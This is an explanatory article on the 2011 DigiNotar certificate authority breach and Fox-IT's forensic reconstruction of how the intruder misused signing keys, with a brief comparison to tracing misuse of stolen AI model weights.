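# Reconstructing signing key misuse after the DigiNotar breach, and whether the same could be done for stolen AI model weights

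## Certificates, signing keys and the breach at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA), an organisation that signs certificates so that browsers and other software will trust them. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of its servers and used its secret signing keys to issue hundreds of certificates for names such as google.com, skype.com and www.cia.gov. Someone then used one of these certificates to intercept Google traffic in Iran. DigiNotar, the browser makers and the Dutch government needed to know what the keys had signed and who had used them. Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, found part of the answer in records that the intruder had been able to alter.

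After a break-in, an AI developer would similarly need to find out who had run or copied its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whether it could do so would depend, as at DigiNotar, on which records existed before the break-in and who had been able to change them.

### One visit to a website

When someone opens Gmail in a browser, the browser encrypts the connection, but encryption alone doesn't show who is at the other end, since an impostor can encrypt too. The web server therefore begins by sending a certificate, a small file that contains the site's name, a public key, the name of the certificate authority (CA) that issued it, the dates between which it is valid, and a serial number assigned by the CA. The server proves that the certificate is its own by using the private key that matches the public one.

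The certificate file ends with the CA's signature, which the CA computes from the rest of the certificate with its signing key. Anyone can check the signature with the CA's public key, and changing a single letter of the site's name would make the check fail. To produce a signature that passes, someone must either have the signing key or get its owner's equipment to use it.

A browser comes with a list of CAs to trust. In 2011 there were about 600 of them, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a comment on the case by ENISA, the European Union's network security agency. A browser would accept a valid certificate for any site from any of these CAs. Google could choose where to buy its own certificates, but a browser would still have accepted one for google.com from a small Dutch company with which Google had no dealings.

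The remaining check is whether the CA has revoked the certificate before its expiry date, for instance because the site has lost control of its private key or because the CA should never have issued the certificate. To revoke a certificate, the CA puts its serial number on a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the certificates it has cancelled. Software can fetch that list or query the CA directly through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). As Prins explained in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (2011), the first of Fox-IT's two reports on the case, browsers of the time sent the serial number to the CA's OCSP server as soon as they connected to a secure site, and got back "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If the CA had no record of the serial number, the normal answer was "good".

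A rogue certificate is one validly signed with a CA's key but never authorised by the CA, so it passes every check in this sequence. Only revocation can stop it, and the CA has to know a certificate's serial number to revoke it. Even then, the protection is unreliable. ENISA pointed out that browsers often made no OCSP check, or gave no clear warning when one failed. An attacker still has to direct the victim's traffic to their own server, but after that the victim sees nothing suspicious in the browser.

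### Using a key and copying it

Anyone who copies a signing key can sign with it anywhere, so CAs keep their keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) rather than in ordinary files. An HSM holds the keys and signs on request without releasing them unencrypted. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes four HSMs at DigiNotar, all reachable over a network. The HSM for the main CA servers, which ran the software that sends certificates to be signed, stood in a room behind two sluice doors, a hand scanner and a PIN code.

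Normally, a customer requested a certificate on DigiNotar's website, staff vetted the request, and a second person had to approve it. An employee then passed it to one of the CA servers. The server could get a signature only if the right key was active in the HSM, and an authorised employee had to activate that key with a smartcard and another PIN. While the key was active, the CA software automatically signed any request that reached it.

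An intruder who controlled a CA server did not need a copy of the key. If the key was active, he could have the module sign for him remotely, and the hand scanner would not stop him. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe this kind of misuse. It differs from the theft of a key in two ways that matter to a later investigation. Someone who only uses a key has to stop when he loses access, and every signature he obtains passes through the CA's own machines, where it can leave a trace. A thief who has copied the key can sign on his own computer for as long as others trust the key, and the CA's records will contain nothing about what he signs.

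An intruder who uses a signing key without stealing it can still do lasting harm. In one evening in July 2011, the intruder at DigiNotar made the Google certificate that later turned up in Iran, and it was valid until July 2013.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model acquires in training, many billions of them in a large model. Anyone with a copy of them and the matching software and hardware can run the model. As with signing keys, an intruder can use weights without copying them. Someone with a stolen password can query the model on the developer's machines, and the developer may have a record of it, while someone who copies the files can run the model elsewhere, unobserved. Stolen weights are harder to disable than a stolen signing key. Browser makers can make the key useless by removing the compromised CA from their trusted lists, but copied weights work whether or not anyone trusts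 them.

### DigiNotar and its government certificates

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a privately owned collaboration of notaries, and its customers came to include lawyers, judicial officers, companies and ministries. In 2011 it belonged to VASCO, an American security company. Website certificates were a sideline, although most of the world's browsers would accept one that DigiNotar issued for Google. VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a press statement issued two days after the breach became public, put revenue from these certificates at less than 100,000 euros for the first half of the year.

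Two other products mattered more in the Netherlands. DigiNotar issued qualified certificates, which let people sign documents electronically with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. It also issued certificates within PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's own certificate system. The state held the top-level key and had signed a certificate for DigiNotar's key, so software that trusted the state also trusted DigiNotar's government certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues list several services that relied on these government certificates, including the one citizens used to prove their identity online, vehicle registration and real estate registration.

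If the intruder had issued government certificates, he could pose as a Dutch public body with the state's authority behind him. But withdrawing all of DigiNotar's government certificates as a precaution would cut off working services. This kind of dependence also limited Fox-IT's inquiry. It never examined two systems because they were too important to the tax and customs administration to switch off.

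### The events of 2011

The final report gives the following order of events.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder gets into two web servers at the outer edge of DigiNotar's network |
| 1 July | He reaches the secure network segment, which holds the CA servers |
| 2 July | First attempts to create rogue certificates |
| 10 July | First rogue certificate |
| 19 July | A routine check, restored after a failure, brings the rogue certificates to light |
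| End of July | DigiNotar believes that it has contained the incident |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts details of a rogue Google certificate |
| 30 August | DigiNotar hires Fox-IT |
| 3 September | The Dutch state withdraws its trust in DigiNotar; a director acting for the state takes charge of operations |
| 20 September | A court in Haarlem declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

Some dates differ between documents. The government's letter accompanying the interim report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, mentions a possible first reconnaissance on 6 June, which does not appear in the final timeline. Prins wrote that the Google certificate became public knowledge on the evening of 29 August, a day after the forum post. Neither difference much changes the overall timeline, in which the intruder was inside for about a month before anyone noticed, and the public heard of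 it forty days after that.

### How the first containment failed

DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the records in its back office. The test had not been working for some time before 19 July. When it ran again that day, it found certificates with no matching order in the back office. The intruder had made the first of them nine days earlier. DigiNotar formed an incident team and immediately revoked 128 certificates.

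The servers were still issuing rogue certificates the next morning, 20 July. Fox-IT later found in the logs a burst of 124 new ones at 8:57 a.m. According to DigiNotar's incident log book, staff who started the console of one CA server that day saw it issuing them and shut the machine down. DigiNotar told Fox-IT that this was an isolated event which had only reproduced an earlier batch, and that measures already in place had kept the certificates from getting out. Staff also found a script containing a message from the intruder. According to Prins, they found 129 more certificates on 20 July and revoked them on the 21st. An outside security firm came in on 25 July and delivered its report on 27 July, the same day DigiNotar revoked another 75 certificates.

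That makes 332 certificates in three rounds. Fox-IT would eventually identify 531.

VASCO said in its statement of 30 August that an external audit had concluded in July that all the fraudulent certificates were revoked. DigiNotar's staff could have established only that they had revoked every rogue certificate they had found. They searched the CA software's own records, on servers where the intruder had administrator rights, and the serial number of the Google certificate was no longer there. Fox-IT later recovered it from a deleted database file. The auditor had also seen only part of the break-in. Its report named one or two compromised CA servers (Fox-IT's two accounts of it differ), but Fox-IT found that the intruder had been on all eight.

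On 28 July DigiNotar discovered that a computer in Iran had been checking the status of one of the rogue certificates, which suggests that somebody was at least trying them out. This warning is hard to reconcile with the company's belief that the matter was closed.

The July measures may have shut the intruder out. The last traffic from DigiNotar's network to an address that Fox-IT linked to him dates from 22 July, and his last known trace on the outer web servers dates from 24 July. But shutting him out would not have affected the certificates he had already obtained, and large-scale interception with the Google certificate started on 4 August.

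DigiNotar kept all of this from its customers and the authorities, and ENISA judged that prompt reporting would have limited the damage considerably. The matter became public after an Iranian user asked on a Google support forum on 28 August about a warning in Chrome. The warning came from an extra check that Google had built into the browser for certificates on its own sites. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which told DigiNotar, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. Prins's summary of the earlier investigations also lists a Google certificate as found and revoked on 29 July. The final report omits that entry, which may be an error for the August date.

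Even then VASCO maintained that the government side of the business was "completely unaffected". Three days later, on 2 September, Fox-IT's preliminary work showed that the intruder had been on the server for qualified and government certificates, and the cabinet withdrew its trust in the company the next day. The interior minister wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2011), a letter of 9 November, that there had been unmistakable signals that someone might have compromised the issuing of government certificates. Nobody had shown that a rogue government certificate existed, but the state acted because nobody could rule it out.

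### Fox-IT's two reports

Almost everything outsiders know about the technical side of the breach comes from two documents that the same firm wrote a year apart for different clients.

DigiNotar commissioned the 13-page interim report from Fox-IT, which had less than a week to produce it. Prins, Fox-IT's chief executive, wrote that an in-depth investigation was impossible in that time, and his team had not yet looked at the firewall logs. The report is dated 5 September 2011, and the Dutch state published it that day.

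The final report of 13 August 2012 has 101 pages and names the Ministry of the Interior as the customer, because the ministry had taken the lead once it understood how serious the breach was. By then Fox-IT had made some 400 disk images of 265 systems. The report became public later that year, when the minister, Spies, sent it to parliament, saying that it contained much more detail than the interim report but no different insights or conclusions. That is fair on the main points, but it understates the difference on what the keys had signed. In September 2011 Prins had "no indication" of certificates beyond the 531 already known, though he allowed that others might exist. In the final report, Hoogstraaten and colleagues had the same 531 but said that their list was not exhaustive and that the true total could not be verified.

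The change of client also changed what Fox-IT looked for. DigiNotar had wanted to know, among other things, how the intruder had moved through its network. The ministry cared most about the extent of the damage and the government certificates, while the police and the public prosecutor wanted evidence against the intruder. Most of that evidence went to them and was left out of the published report. Fox-IT did not secure about 40 workstations, the backup tapes and nearly all the machines at DigiNotar's second location as evidence, at the ministry's request. The intruder's exact route became less important, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn that their account of it is less certain as a result.

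## How investigators traced the intruder to the signing servers

The intruder could change the logs on the CA servers, so Fox-IT had to work out which machines he had reached from traces he had left elsewhere or failed to remove. It found most of them on DigiNotar's main web server, in the firewall's records, and in the browser caches of the CA servers.

### What Fox-IT collected and what it left out

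Fox-IT first copied the disks of the CA servers and of the machine that stored the firewall's records. The Dutch police then asked for more, and the collection eventually grew to about 400 disk images, which took up seven terabytes after compression. A disk image is a copy of everything on a disk, including the remains of deleted files.

Most of the machines were still in use, so Fox-IT installed software that let it examine them over the network without switching them off. This kept DigiNotar's services running but slowed down copying the data, and any running program could overwrite old traces in the meantime.

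Besides the two tax systems, some 40 workstations and the backup tapes, Fox-IT left out an unknown number of laptops. The number is unknown because DigiNotar could not produce a complete list of its equipment. The second site may be the most serious gap. It held seven standby CA servers, which were switched on, and its own HSM. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that Fox-IT secured only one system there, although their own equipment list has evidence numbers for two of the standby CA servers. The firewall had blocked connection attempts from that site's secure segment to the main one, which could mean that the intruder had a foothold there from 1 July. Fox-IT left this for a possible follow-up investigation.

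### Deleted log lines from the web server

The intruder had come in through web servers that ran outdated software. He placed a script on the main one, in a folder that had probably been out of use for some time. Opening the script in a browser brought up a page that he used to transfer files in both directions between the internet and machines deep inside DigiNotar's network. Each visit to the page should have left a line in the web server's access log.

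The access logs up to 11 July were missing, a gap that covers the whole period from the break-in to the first rogue certificates. DigiNotar thought that one of its administrators had looked at them briefly, seen nothing remarkable, and deleted them when the disk filled up. The disk itself survived partly by luck. After the server crashed, staff built its replacement on other hardware and left the old data in place.

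Deleting a file usually removes only the disk's record of where the file is, and the contents stay until new data overwrites them. New data had overwritten parts of the logs, so Fox-IT could not use ordinary recovery software. But each line of an access log can be read on its own, since it contains the time, the visitor's address, the page requested and the type of browser. Fox-IT searched the entire disk image for text containing the folder's name and recovered 1,583 log entries.

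These entries showed connections to the folder from 13 internal machines and 26 outside addresses. Fox-IT concluded that the intruder had probably compromised 12 of the internal machines, including six CA servers. The thirteenth was a relay that had probably only passed on requests from neighbouring machines. From the outside addresses, Fox-IT excluded Google's web crawler and four Dutch and Belgian addresses that appeared only while DigiNotar was responding to the incident. The intruder had probably used the remaining 21.

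Investigators also recovered the names of 125 files that had been in the folder, which was empty by the time Fox-IT looked. Some names, such as "qualifieddata.zip" and "dbpub.zip", match DigiNotar's own systems. Another, "tijdstempel.pfx" (Dutch for "timestamp"), has the extension used for files that can hold a certificate and its private key. But a file's name is weak evidence of what it contained, and the overwritten entries may have listed other files.

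### 112,840,345 firewall records

DigiNotar's firewall stood between the 24 segments of its network and logged every connection that it allowed or blocked. Fox-IT exported the 112,840,345 records for June and July 2011. Each record gives the time, the sending and receiving machines, the port (a number that indicates the type of service) and whether the connection went through. The records don't contain what was sent, and the fields that Hoogstraaten and colleagues list don't include the amount of data, which would matter a great deal to anyone investigating the theft of something as large as a set of model weights.

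To find the intruder among the ordinary traffic, Fox-IT looked for known suspicious addresses and unusual connections. For example, it found 3,062 connections from the secure segment to other segments on the port for encrypted web traffic. Of these, 2,970 came from two servers that made the same connections before and after the break-in. The firewall had blocked 54 of the other 92, all from one CA server, Public-CA, in the early hours of 4 July. Some were aimed at an outside address that Fox-IT had found in one of the intruder's tools, and others at an address that matched no DigiNotar server and was presumably a typing error. The remaining 38 had reached servers at the outer edge of the network.

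Public-CA had also connected to the main web server at fixed times each day, which suggests a scheduled program. DigiNotar's investigators had found a program on Public-CA that packed up files and uploaded them to the intruder's folder. The last of these regular connections came at 7:09 a.m. on 20 July, nearly two hours before a burst of 124 rogue certificates was issued. DigiNotar said those certificates never left its network. The firewall records fit that account, although the certificates could have left by another route.

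Other anomalies have no clear explanation. A server in the secure segment normally made six connections a day to the mail server, but on the night of 2 July it made about 4,100. The intruder may have been sending out data. DigiNotar suggested that the traffic might have come from intensive testing of another CA server, which used email to transport data.

The main weakness of the firewall records is that they cover only traffic between network segments. The CA servers were in the same segment as their HSM, so they could exchange data with it without going through the firewall. The 112 million records would therefore not include the requests the intruder used to obtain his signatures.

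Traffic addressed to the firewall itself was an exception, and it gave Fox-IT its first sign of the intruder in the secure segment. At 1:16 a.m. on 1 July, a workstation there began trying to connect to the firewall's address. Fox-IT presumed that the intruder was scanning the whole segment for machines that would answer, and that the log had recorded only the attempts to reach the firewall.

Fox-IT thought the intruder entered the secure segment through this workstation, but it never examined the machine. Hoogstraaten and colleagues attribute this to the limits on the investigation, and they list his route into the segment among their unanswered questions. The most important step in the break-in, the move from the office network to the signing servers, is therefore inferred from a handful of blocked connections.

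The firewall records were harder to alter than the CA servers' logs, because the intruder would have had to break into a separate machine. Fox-IT did not list that machine as compromised, but it left checking the records' integrity for later research.

### Pages in the browser cache

Fox-IT found saved or recoverable copies of the intruder's file-exchange page on five CA servers. He had worked on those servers through remote desktop connections and opened the page there in Internet Explorer, which saves copies of the pages it opens. Only he knew of the page at the time, so Fox-IT treated any machine with a copy as compromised. The copies also showed when he had first opened the page and under which user account.

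The browser on Root-CA, the server that managed DigiNotar's top-level certificates, saved the page at 4:40:06 a.m. Dutch time on 2 July. The firewall logged a connection from Root-CA to the main web server in the same second. To fake this match, someone would have had to plant consistent entries on two machines, so it is some of the best evidence in the case.

It proves that the intruder was using Root-CA, but not that he got anything signed there. Fox-IT looked for signs that he had tried to operate the HSM directly. On Qualified-CA, the server for qualified and government certificates, the software files for communicating with the HSM had unusual dates from the night of 2 July. The files matched the manufacturer's checksums of the originals. Fox-IT couldn't tell whether he had never changed the files or had changed them and then put the originals back.

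### Six CA servers or eight

In the summary of Fox-IT's report, Hoogstraaten and colleagues state that the intruder compromised all eight CA servers. The press repeated this, and Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reported that he had "complete control of all eight". But the list of compromised machines in the report's ninth chapter includes only six CA servers, omitting Test-CA and Nova-CA, which issued certificates for the Dutch Bar Association.

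| CA server | In the recovered web-server log | In the firewall records | First cached page (Dutch time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-CA | Yes | Yes | 2 July, 00:14 |
| Qualified-CA | Yes | Yes | 2 July, 01:48 |
| Root-CA | Yes | Yes | 2 July, 04:40 |
| Relation-CA | Yes | Yes | 2 July, 22:35 |
| Public-CA | Yes | Yes | 3 July, 13:03 |
| CCV-CA | Yes | Yes | None listed, but password-cracking tools on the disk |
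| Nova-CA | No | No suspicious traffic listed | None listed |
| Test-CA | No | No suspicious traffic listed | None listed |

Hoogstraaten and colleagues say at one point that the cached pages showed the compromise of all the CA servers, but the pages they list come from five, and their chapter on disk evidence doesn't cover Nova-CA or Test-CA. A better argument for counting all eight as compromised is that the CA servers in the secure segment belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines under common administration. By 1:48 a.m. on 2 July the intruder was using an account with administrator rights over that domain, so he could presumably have logged in to Nova-CA and Test-CA whenever he liked. That is reason enough not to trust those two servers, but it doesn't show that he logged in to them.

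The same list has 20 machines, and the evidence for some is weaker than for others. It includes a server in the office network about which no conclusion was possible, according to an earlier chapter. The list may also be incomplete, since Fox-IT did not do a full survey and thought the intruder had the opportunity to compromise many more machines.

### Where the intruder was

The outside addresses in the web-server log were in countries as far apart as Finland and Australia. Most of them probably belonged to proxies, computers that pass on traffic so that the recipient sees the proxy's address instead of the sender's.

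On 24 July, the date of his last known trace, the intruder seems to have briefly forgotten to use a proxy. At 3:16:48 p.m. Dutch time, the web server received a request for his script from an address in Iran. Five seconds later it received another from a proxy in the Netherlands that he had used many times. Both requests showed the same browser version and operating system. Fox-IT concluded that he had noticed his mistake and corrected it. The Iranian address led to a subscriber with an ordinary DSL broadband line.

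The Iranian address also appeared in logs from outside DigiNotar's network. One of the intruder's tools connected to a server in the United Kingdom, and Fox-IT examined a copy of that server after an official request for assistance. Its logs showed the address downloading a file called "mails.rar" several times on 19 July, the day DigiNotar discovered the rogue certificates, although the intruder may have been able to alter these logs as well. Someone also used the address to query DigiNotar's OCSP server about a rogue Yahoo certificate.

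Hoogstraaten and colleagues add that this address and four other Iranian ones lay close together, but they describe the range in two incompatible ways, as a "class A" network, which has 16,777,216 addresses, and as a "/24", which has 256. Five suspicious addresses in the smaller block would be a striking coincidence, but five in the larger one would mean very little. The published report leaves out the addresses, so outsiders can't check which description is right.

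Even without that argument, the intruder was most likely in Iran, since the same address appears in three separate sets of logs. But the intruder could have relayed traffic through someone else's hijacked computer on that broadband line, and Fox-IT wrote only that the mistake "may" have revealed the intruder's true address.

### Who the intruder was

An IP address identifies an internet connection at a particular time. To identify the person using it, the police would need the provider's subscriber records, in this case from Iran, and evidence of who was at the keyboard. Hoogstraaten and colleagues don't claim to have identified anyone, and they use "intruder" to mean one or more people of either sex.

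Investigators found a script on Public-CA containing a personal message, a kind of signature, with the words "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same words had appeared after a March 2011 breach at Comodo, another certificate authority, which had also led to rogue certificates. The match suggests a link between the two cases but doesn't prove one, because the press had been reporting the Comodo hacker's claims for months and anyone could have copied his slogan.

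A footnote in Fox-IT's report contains stronger evidence. Someone posting online as "ComodoHacker" had signed a small Windows program with the rogue Google certificate used in Iran. Anyone whose traffic was intercepted could have a copy of the certificate, but signing with it required the matching private key. ComodoHacker therefore either requested the certificate or had access to the requester's key, and whoever ran the interception could also have had that access.

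A self-described 21-year-old Iranian student also claimed the break-in. He told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that he had worked alone and had then informed "certain people in Iran" about the certificates. SecurityWeek accepted the claim and treated the message in the script as his calling card. But PBS (2011) reported speculation that he was Turkish and had help, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Iranian government may be behind hack of Dutch security firm* (2011) raised the possibility of state involvement. His account is compatible with this, since he could have obtained the certificates alone and others could have used them. Fox-IT published nothing that confirms his age, his nationality or his claim that he worked alone.

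DigiNotar reported the break-in to the police on 5 September 2011. The police seized two of the servers that the intruder had used, and Fox-IT gave the police its full list of addresses. As far as is publicly known, no prosecutor has charged anyone with the break-in, so no court has tested the evidence about the intruder's identity.

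## What the tampered logs and missing key records could prove

Fox-IT could not tell what the intruder had signed on a CA server just from knowing he had been there, so it checked the certificate software's logs. On two of the eight servers, Public-CA and Relation-CA, the log listed hundreds of rogue certificates. Fox-IT found none in the logs of the other six, which included Qualified-CA, the server for government certificates. The Dutch state had to decide how far it could rely on that finding.

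### Entries and missing entries

DigiNotar's certificate software, made by the security company RSA, wrote its log to the disk of the server it ran on. Each entry had a sequence number, a time and the address of the machine involved. Entries for signatures also gave the name on the certificate, but not its serial number. DigiNotar kept no second copy on a separate log server. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Had Total Control Over DigiNotar Servers, Report* quotes the interim report on this point: "No secure central network logging is in place". A copy on a neighbouring CA server would have been no safer, because one user name and password gave access to all of them.

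The intruder had administrator rights, so he could have changed the logs, replaced them with earlier versions or switched the logging off. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore caution throughout their report that suspicious entries allow only "inconclusive observations" about what the intruder did, and that a lack of such entries doesn't show he did nothing.

The first half of the rule is stricter than it needs to be. The intruder had little reason to forge evidence of his own break-in, though he could have, and other records often support the log entries. For example, the first odd signing attempts in Relation-CA's log date from 7:59 p.m. on 2 July, an hour after someone created an unauthorised script on the same server. Fox-IT itself called it "evident" that authorities on Public-CA and Relation-CA had issued rogue certificates.

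If the log has no suspicious entries, investigators can't tell from it whether the intruder signed nothing or signed something and removed the traces.

Anyone who had only Root-CA's log would have concluded that nothing happened there in the early hours of 2 July. Fox-IT found nothing unusual in the log, but the server's browser had saved pages from the certificate software's management interface that night. They show the intruder searching for certificates, opening request forms and, judging by one page's name, submitting a request at 3:10 a.m. About an hour later part of the software crashed, probably because of his experiments. The lack of log entries doesn't prove that he deleted any, since the software may not have logged requests that nobody signed.

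### Two log files that failed their check

The software signed blocks of data in its log files, so a later change to a block should make the signature check fail. A DigiNotar employee ran this check on the logs of all the CA servers, and two files failed, both from Public-CA.

One file begins on 11 July and breaks off at 8:57:11 a.m. on 20 July, half a minute after the start of the last burst of rogue certificates. It lacks the closing entries the software normally writes. There may be a harmless reason. Staff shut the server down that morning, which could well have left the end of the file unsigned. The other file starts at 12:19 p.m. the same day, ends two minutes later and has no entries at all. Hoogstraaten and colleagues don't explain why it failed.

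All the other files passed, including the one that lists the 198 rogue certificates issued on Public-CA on 10 July. A pass shows at most that nobody altered the blocks after they were signed. It can't show that the set of files is complete, and an intruder who controlled the software might have been able to get altered blocks signed too.

Fox-IT could not find out whether the software would detect a missing log file, or whether it could keep issuing certificates after logging stopped. The investigators asked RSA, but received nothing they could use in a public report. They reverse engineered the program themselves and eventually stopped pursuing RSA, because the answers mattered less and less to the investigation.

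### Eight hours on the government server

The software started a new log file whenever the server or the logging service restarted. Two successive files from Qualified-CA show that logging stopped at 2:13:40 a.m. on 2 July and resumed at 10:12:43. Hoogstraaten and colleagues presume that the intruder switched logging off.

They list traces from the servers' disks in a separate chapter and in a different time zone, two hours behind Dutch time. Converted and put in order, the events of that night look like this:

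| Dutch time, 2 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:22 | The browser on Qualified-CA saves a page of the certificate software's management interface |
| 01:48 | It saves the intruder's file-exchange page |
| 02:13 | Logging stops on Qualified-CA |
| 02:24 | Date on the HSM communication files on Qualified-CA |
| 03:01 to 03:16 | The browser on Root-CA saves pages of the management interface |
| 03:28 | Log files of the HSM maker's software appear on Root-CA |
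| 04:18 | Part of the certificate software crashes on Root-CA |
| 10:12 | Logging resumes on Qualified-CA |

The files that Qualified-CA used to communicate with the HSM are dated only ten minutes after the logging stopped. Fox-IT checked these files and found that they matched the manufacturer's originals. The timing suggests that the intruder turned to the HSM as soon as the logging stopped, and it is one of the strongest reasons to suspect that he tried to misuse the government keys.

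There is also a good argument that he didn't succeed that night. The earliest certificate Fox-IT counted as rogue dates from 10 July. Between 7 and 9 July he was apparently still experimenting on Public-CA, where someone had old requests signed again outside office hours, including one for a Dutch municipality's website. If he already knew on 2 July how to get certificates signed, it's hard to see why he needed another week of trial and error. But this argument relies on logs from other servers he controlled, and it doesn't apply to the days after 10 July, when he clearly did know how. The dates in the file names show that Qualified-CA's logging restarted on 4 July too, and Fox-IT doesn't explain why.

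Investigators did not notice the gap immediately. In September 2011, *DigiNotar audit* (Frantzen, 2011) summarised the interim report and noted that the logs for government and qualified certificates "appear to be intact", although two certificates there did not match anything valid. That judgement wasn't necessarily careless, because each file passes its check and the gap is visible only when someone compares the end of one file with the start of the next.

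### Six and a half hours on Public-CA

The intruder obtained the 198 certificates from Public-CA in four hours on his most productive evening, the last of them at 11:55 p.m. on 10 July. The gap in the server's log began less than two hours later, at 1:41:19 a.m., and ended at 8:18:42.

The firewall recorded the server's scheduled connections to the intruder's folder at about 4:09 and 7:09 every morning in that period, so the server was running during the nightly gaps in its log. The intruder could have obtained more certificates during those gaps, so Fox-IT could not treat the log as a complete list. The authorities on Public-CA could not be trusted either way, because they had already issued rogue certificates.

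### Whether anyone altered the logs

SecurityWeek wrote that the intruder altered log files to hide his activity. Based on the interim findings, International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says* reported that parts of the logs of signature creation had been deleted.

The final report is less consistent. Its management summary mentions evidence of tampering with the logs, but a later chapter lists as an open question whether anyone manipulated the log files and, if so, how. Fox-IT found more rogue certificates in the logs than in the database, which established that someone had deleted database records. It also showed that logging had stopped twice. But the report doesn't identify any log entry that someone changed or removed.

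To clear a server with a clean log, an investigator has to show that the intruder could not have altered the log, and here the intruder plainly could have.

### Putting an old copy back

Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe one way the intruder could have hidden his signatures without editing any entries. He could have backed up the certificate database and the logs, issued some certificates and then restored the backup. The certificates would still exist, but the server would have no record of them.

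The software's safeguards might not reveal that someone had replaced the log with an older backup. The signatures in the restored log are valid because it is a genuine earlier version. Deleting an entry from the middle of a log would leave a gap in the sequence numbers, but restoring a backup leaves none because new entries continue from the backup's last number.

If the intruder signed certificates and then restored an earlier copy of the log, the best chance of detecting it would be a backup that someone else made between the two steps, which would still contain the discarded entries. DigiNotar regularly stored backups at its second site, but Fox-IT secured neither the backup tapes nor most of that site. The restored log would also lack routine entries for the lost hours, though a short gap might not stand out. The certificate software had its own function for making a complete backup,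 and Fox-IT left open whether the intruder had used it and what traces that would have left.

There is no direct evidence that he did any of this. He left hundreds of incriminating entries on Public-CA and Relation-CA, so he doesn't seem to have been careful. But someone removed database records from Public-CA, including the serial number of the Google certificate, so he may have wanted to hide some of his traces. He might also have been more careful on the government server, where discovery would have had greater consequences.

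### How much a clean log is worth

A calculation shows how much depends on whether the intruder could alter the log. The figures are illustrative, and Fox-IT made no such estimate.

Suppose that, before looking at a server's log, an investigator thinks it equally likely that the intruder did or did not obtain a rogue certificate there. The log turns out to have no suspicious entries. Let *m* be the probability that the log would look like this even if he had obtained one. If he had not, assume that the log would certainly be clean. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing the evidence, then becomes:

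P(misuse, given a clean log) = 0.5*m* / (0.5*m* + 0.5) = *m* / (*m* + 1)

If the log records 99% of misuse and nobody can alter it, *m* is 0.01. The probability of misuse falls from 50% to about 1%, and most people would consider the server cleared. If the intruder can delete entries, and each entry has a 90% chance of being deleted, only 9.9% of misuse still leaves an entry and *m* rises to 0.901.

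| Type of log | *m* | Probability of misuse after a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Records 99% of misuse, nobody can alter it | 0.01 | 1% |
| Records 99% of misuse, intruder deletes nine entries in ten | 0.901 | 47% |
| Intruder restores an earlier copy of the whole log | 1 | 50% |

In the second case, reading the log has moved the investigator only from 50% to 47%. In the third it has told him nothing.

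These figures are for a single certificate. If the intruder had obtained ten and had the same nine in ten chance of deleting each entry, independently of the others, the chance of a clean log would be only about 35%, and the probability of misuse given a clean log would fall to 26%. A clean log is therefore some evidence against misuse by an intruder who signs a lot and deletes carelessly, but not by one who switches off the logging or restores a backup, because then all the entries disappear together.

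Deletions weaken the evidence from a surviving entry much less than the evidence from a missing one. Suppose a server without any misuse would have a false entry for a rogue certificate one time in a thousand. Even if the intruder deleted nine entries in ten, a misused server would still have an entry 9.9% of the time, 99 times as often as a server without misuse (0.1%). Finding one would raise the probability of misuse from 50% to 99%.

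Even odds may be the wrong starting assumption for Qualified-CA. Its logging also stopped in the middle of the night while the intruder was on the server, which is more likely if he had something to hide. This effect is hard to quantify, but it makes the log weaker evidence that the CA wasn't misused than the table suggests.

### When the keys were active

The HSM signed only with keys that staff had activated by smartcard. If a key had been inactive throughout the break-in, the intruder could not have used it, so its misuse could be ruled out without relying on the logs.

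DigiNotar had no records of when employees activated its keys. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that even an offline record of when the cards were in the HSM could have been evidence that the intruder had not misused a particular authority. A paper register would have been enough, and the intruder couldn't have altered it over the network.

The HSM kept its own logs, but they were limited. The manufacturer recommended storing them on a separate server, which DigiNotar had not done. The device held them only briefly and lost them whenever someone switched it off, which had happened before Fox-IT began its investigation. The report doesn't say who switched it off or when.

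The loss of the HSM's logs may have been the most damaging, because every signature made with these keys had to come from the HSM. Fox-IT thought that the intruder might have bypassed the certificate software and used other software to make the HSM sign, but did not investigate this further. In that case, the certificate software would not have logged those signatures. However, it isn't clear that the HSM's logs listed individual signatures.

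### What the automatic revocation lists proved

Fox-IT found indirect evidence in the CA server logs that keys had been activated. DigiNotar issued certificates under dozens of authority names, each with its own key. Many of these authorities automatically published certificate revocation lists (CRLs). An authority signs its CRL with its key, so each new list meant that the key was active then.

The intruder had no obvious reason to invent such routine entries, so they are fairly reliable even on a server that he controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues list 62 certificate authorities with automatic CRLs on six servers. Each server's database also contained what they took to be references to HSM keys, though some of those keys may belong to authorities that had expired.

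| CA server | Key references in its database | Authorities with automatic CRLs |
|---|---|---|
| Public-CA | 10 | 10 |
| Qualified-CA | 8 | 8 |
| Nova-CA | 3 | 3 |
| Root-CA | 11 | 6 |
| Relation-CA | 15 | 8 |
| Test-CA | 43 | 27 |
| Taxi-CA | 17 | 0 |
| CCV-CA | 10 | 0 |

Eight authorities on Qualified-CA had automatic CRLs, so their keys had been ready to sign. Two of them issued government certificates and one issued qualified certificates. The intruder had been on this server, and the log that might have shown what he did there had an eight-hour gap. This evidence doesn't prove that he made a government certificate, but it rules out the most reassuring explanation, that the keys had been inactive. The keys on Nova-CA, the Dutch Bar Association's server, had not been inactive either, although Fox-IT found no trace of the intruder there.

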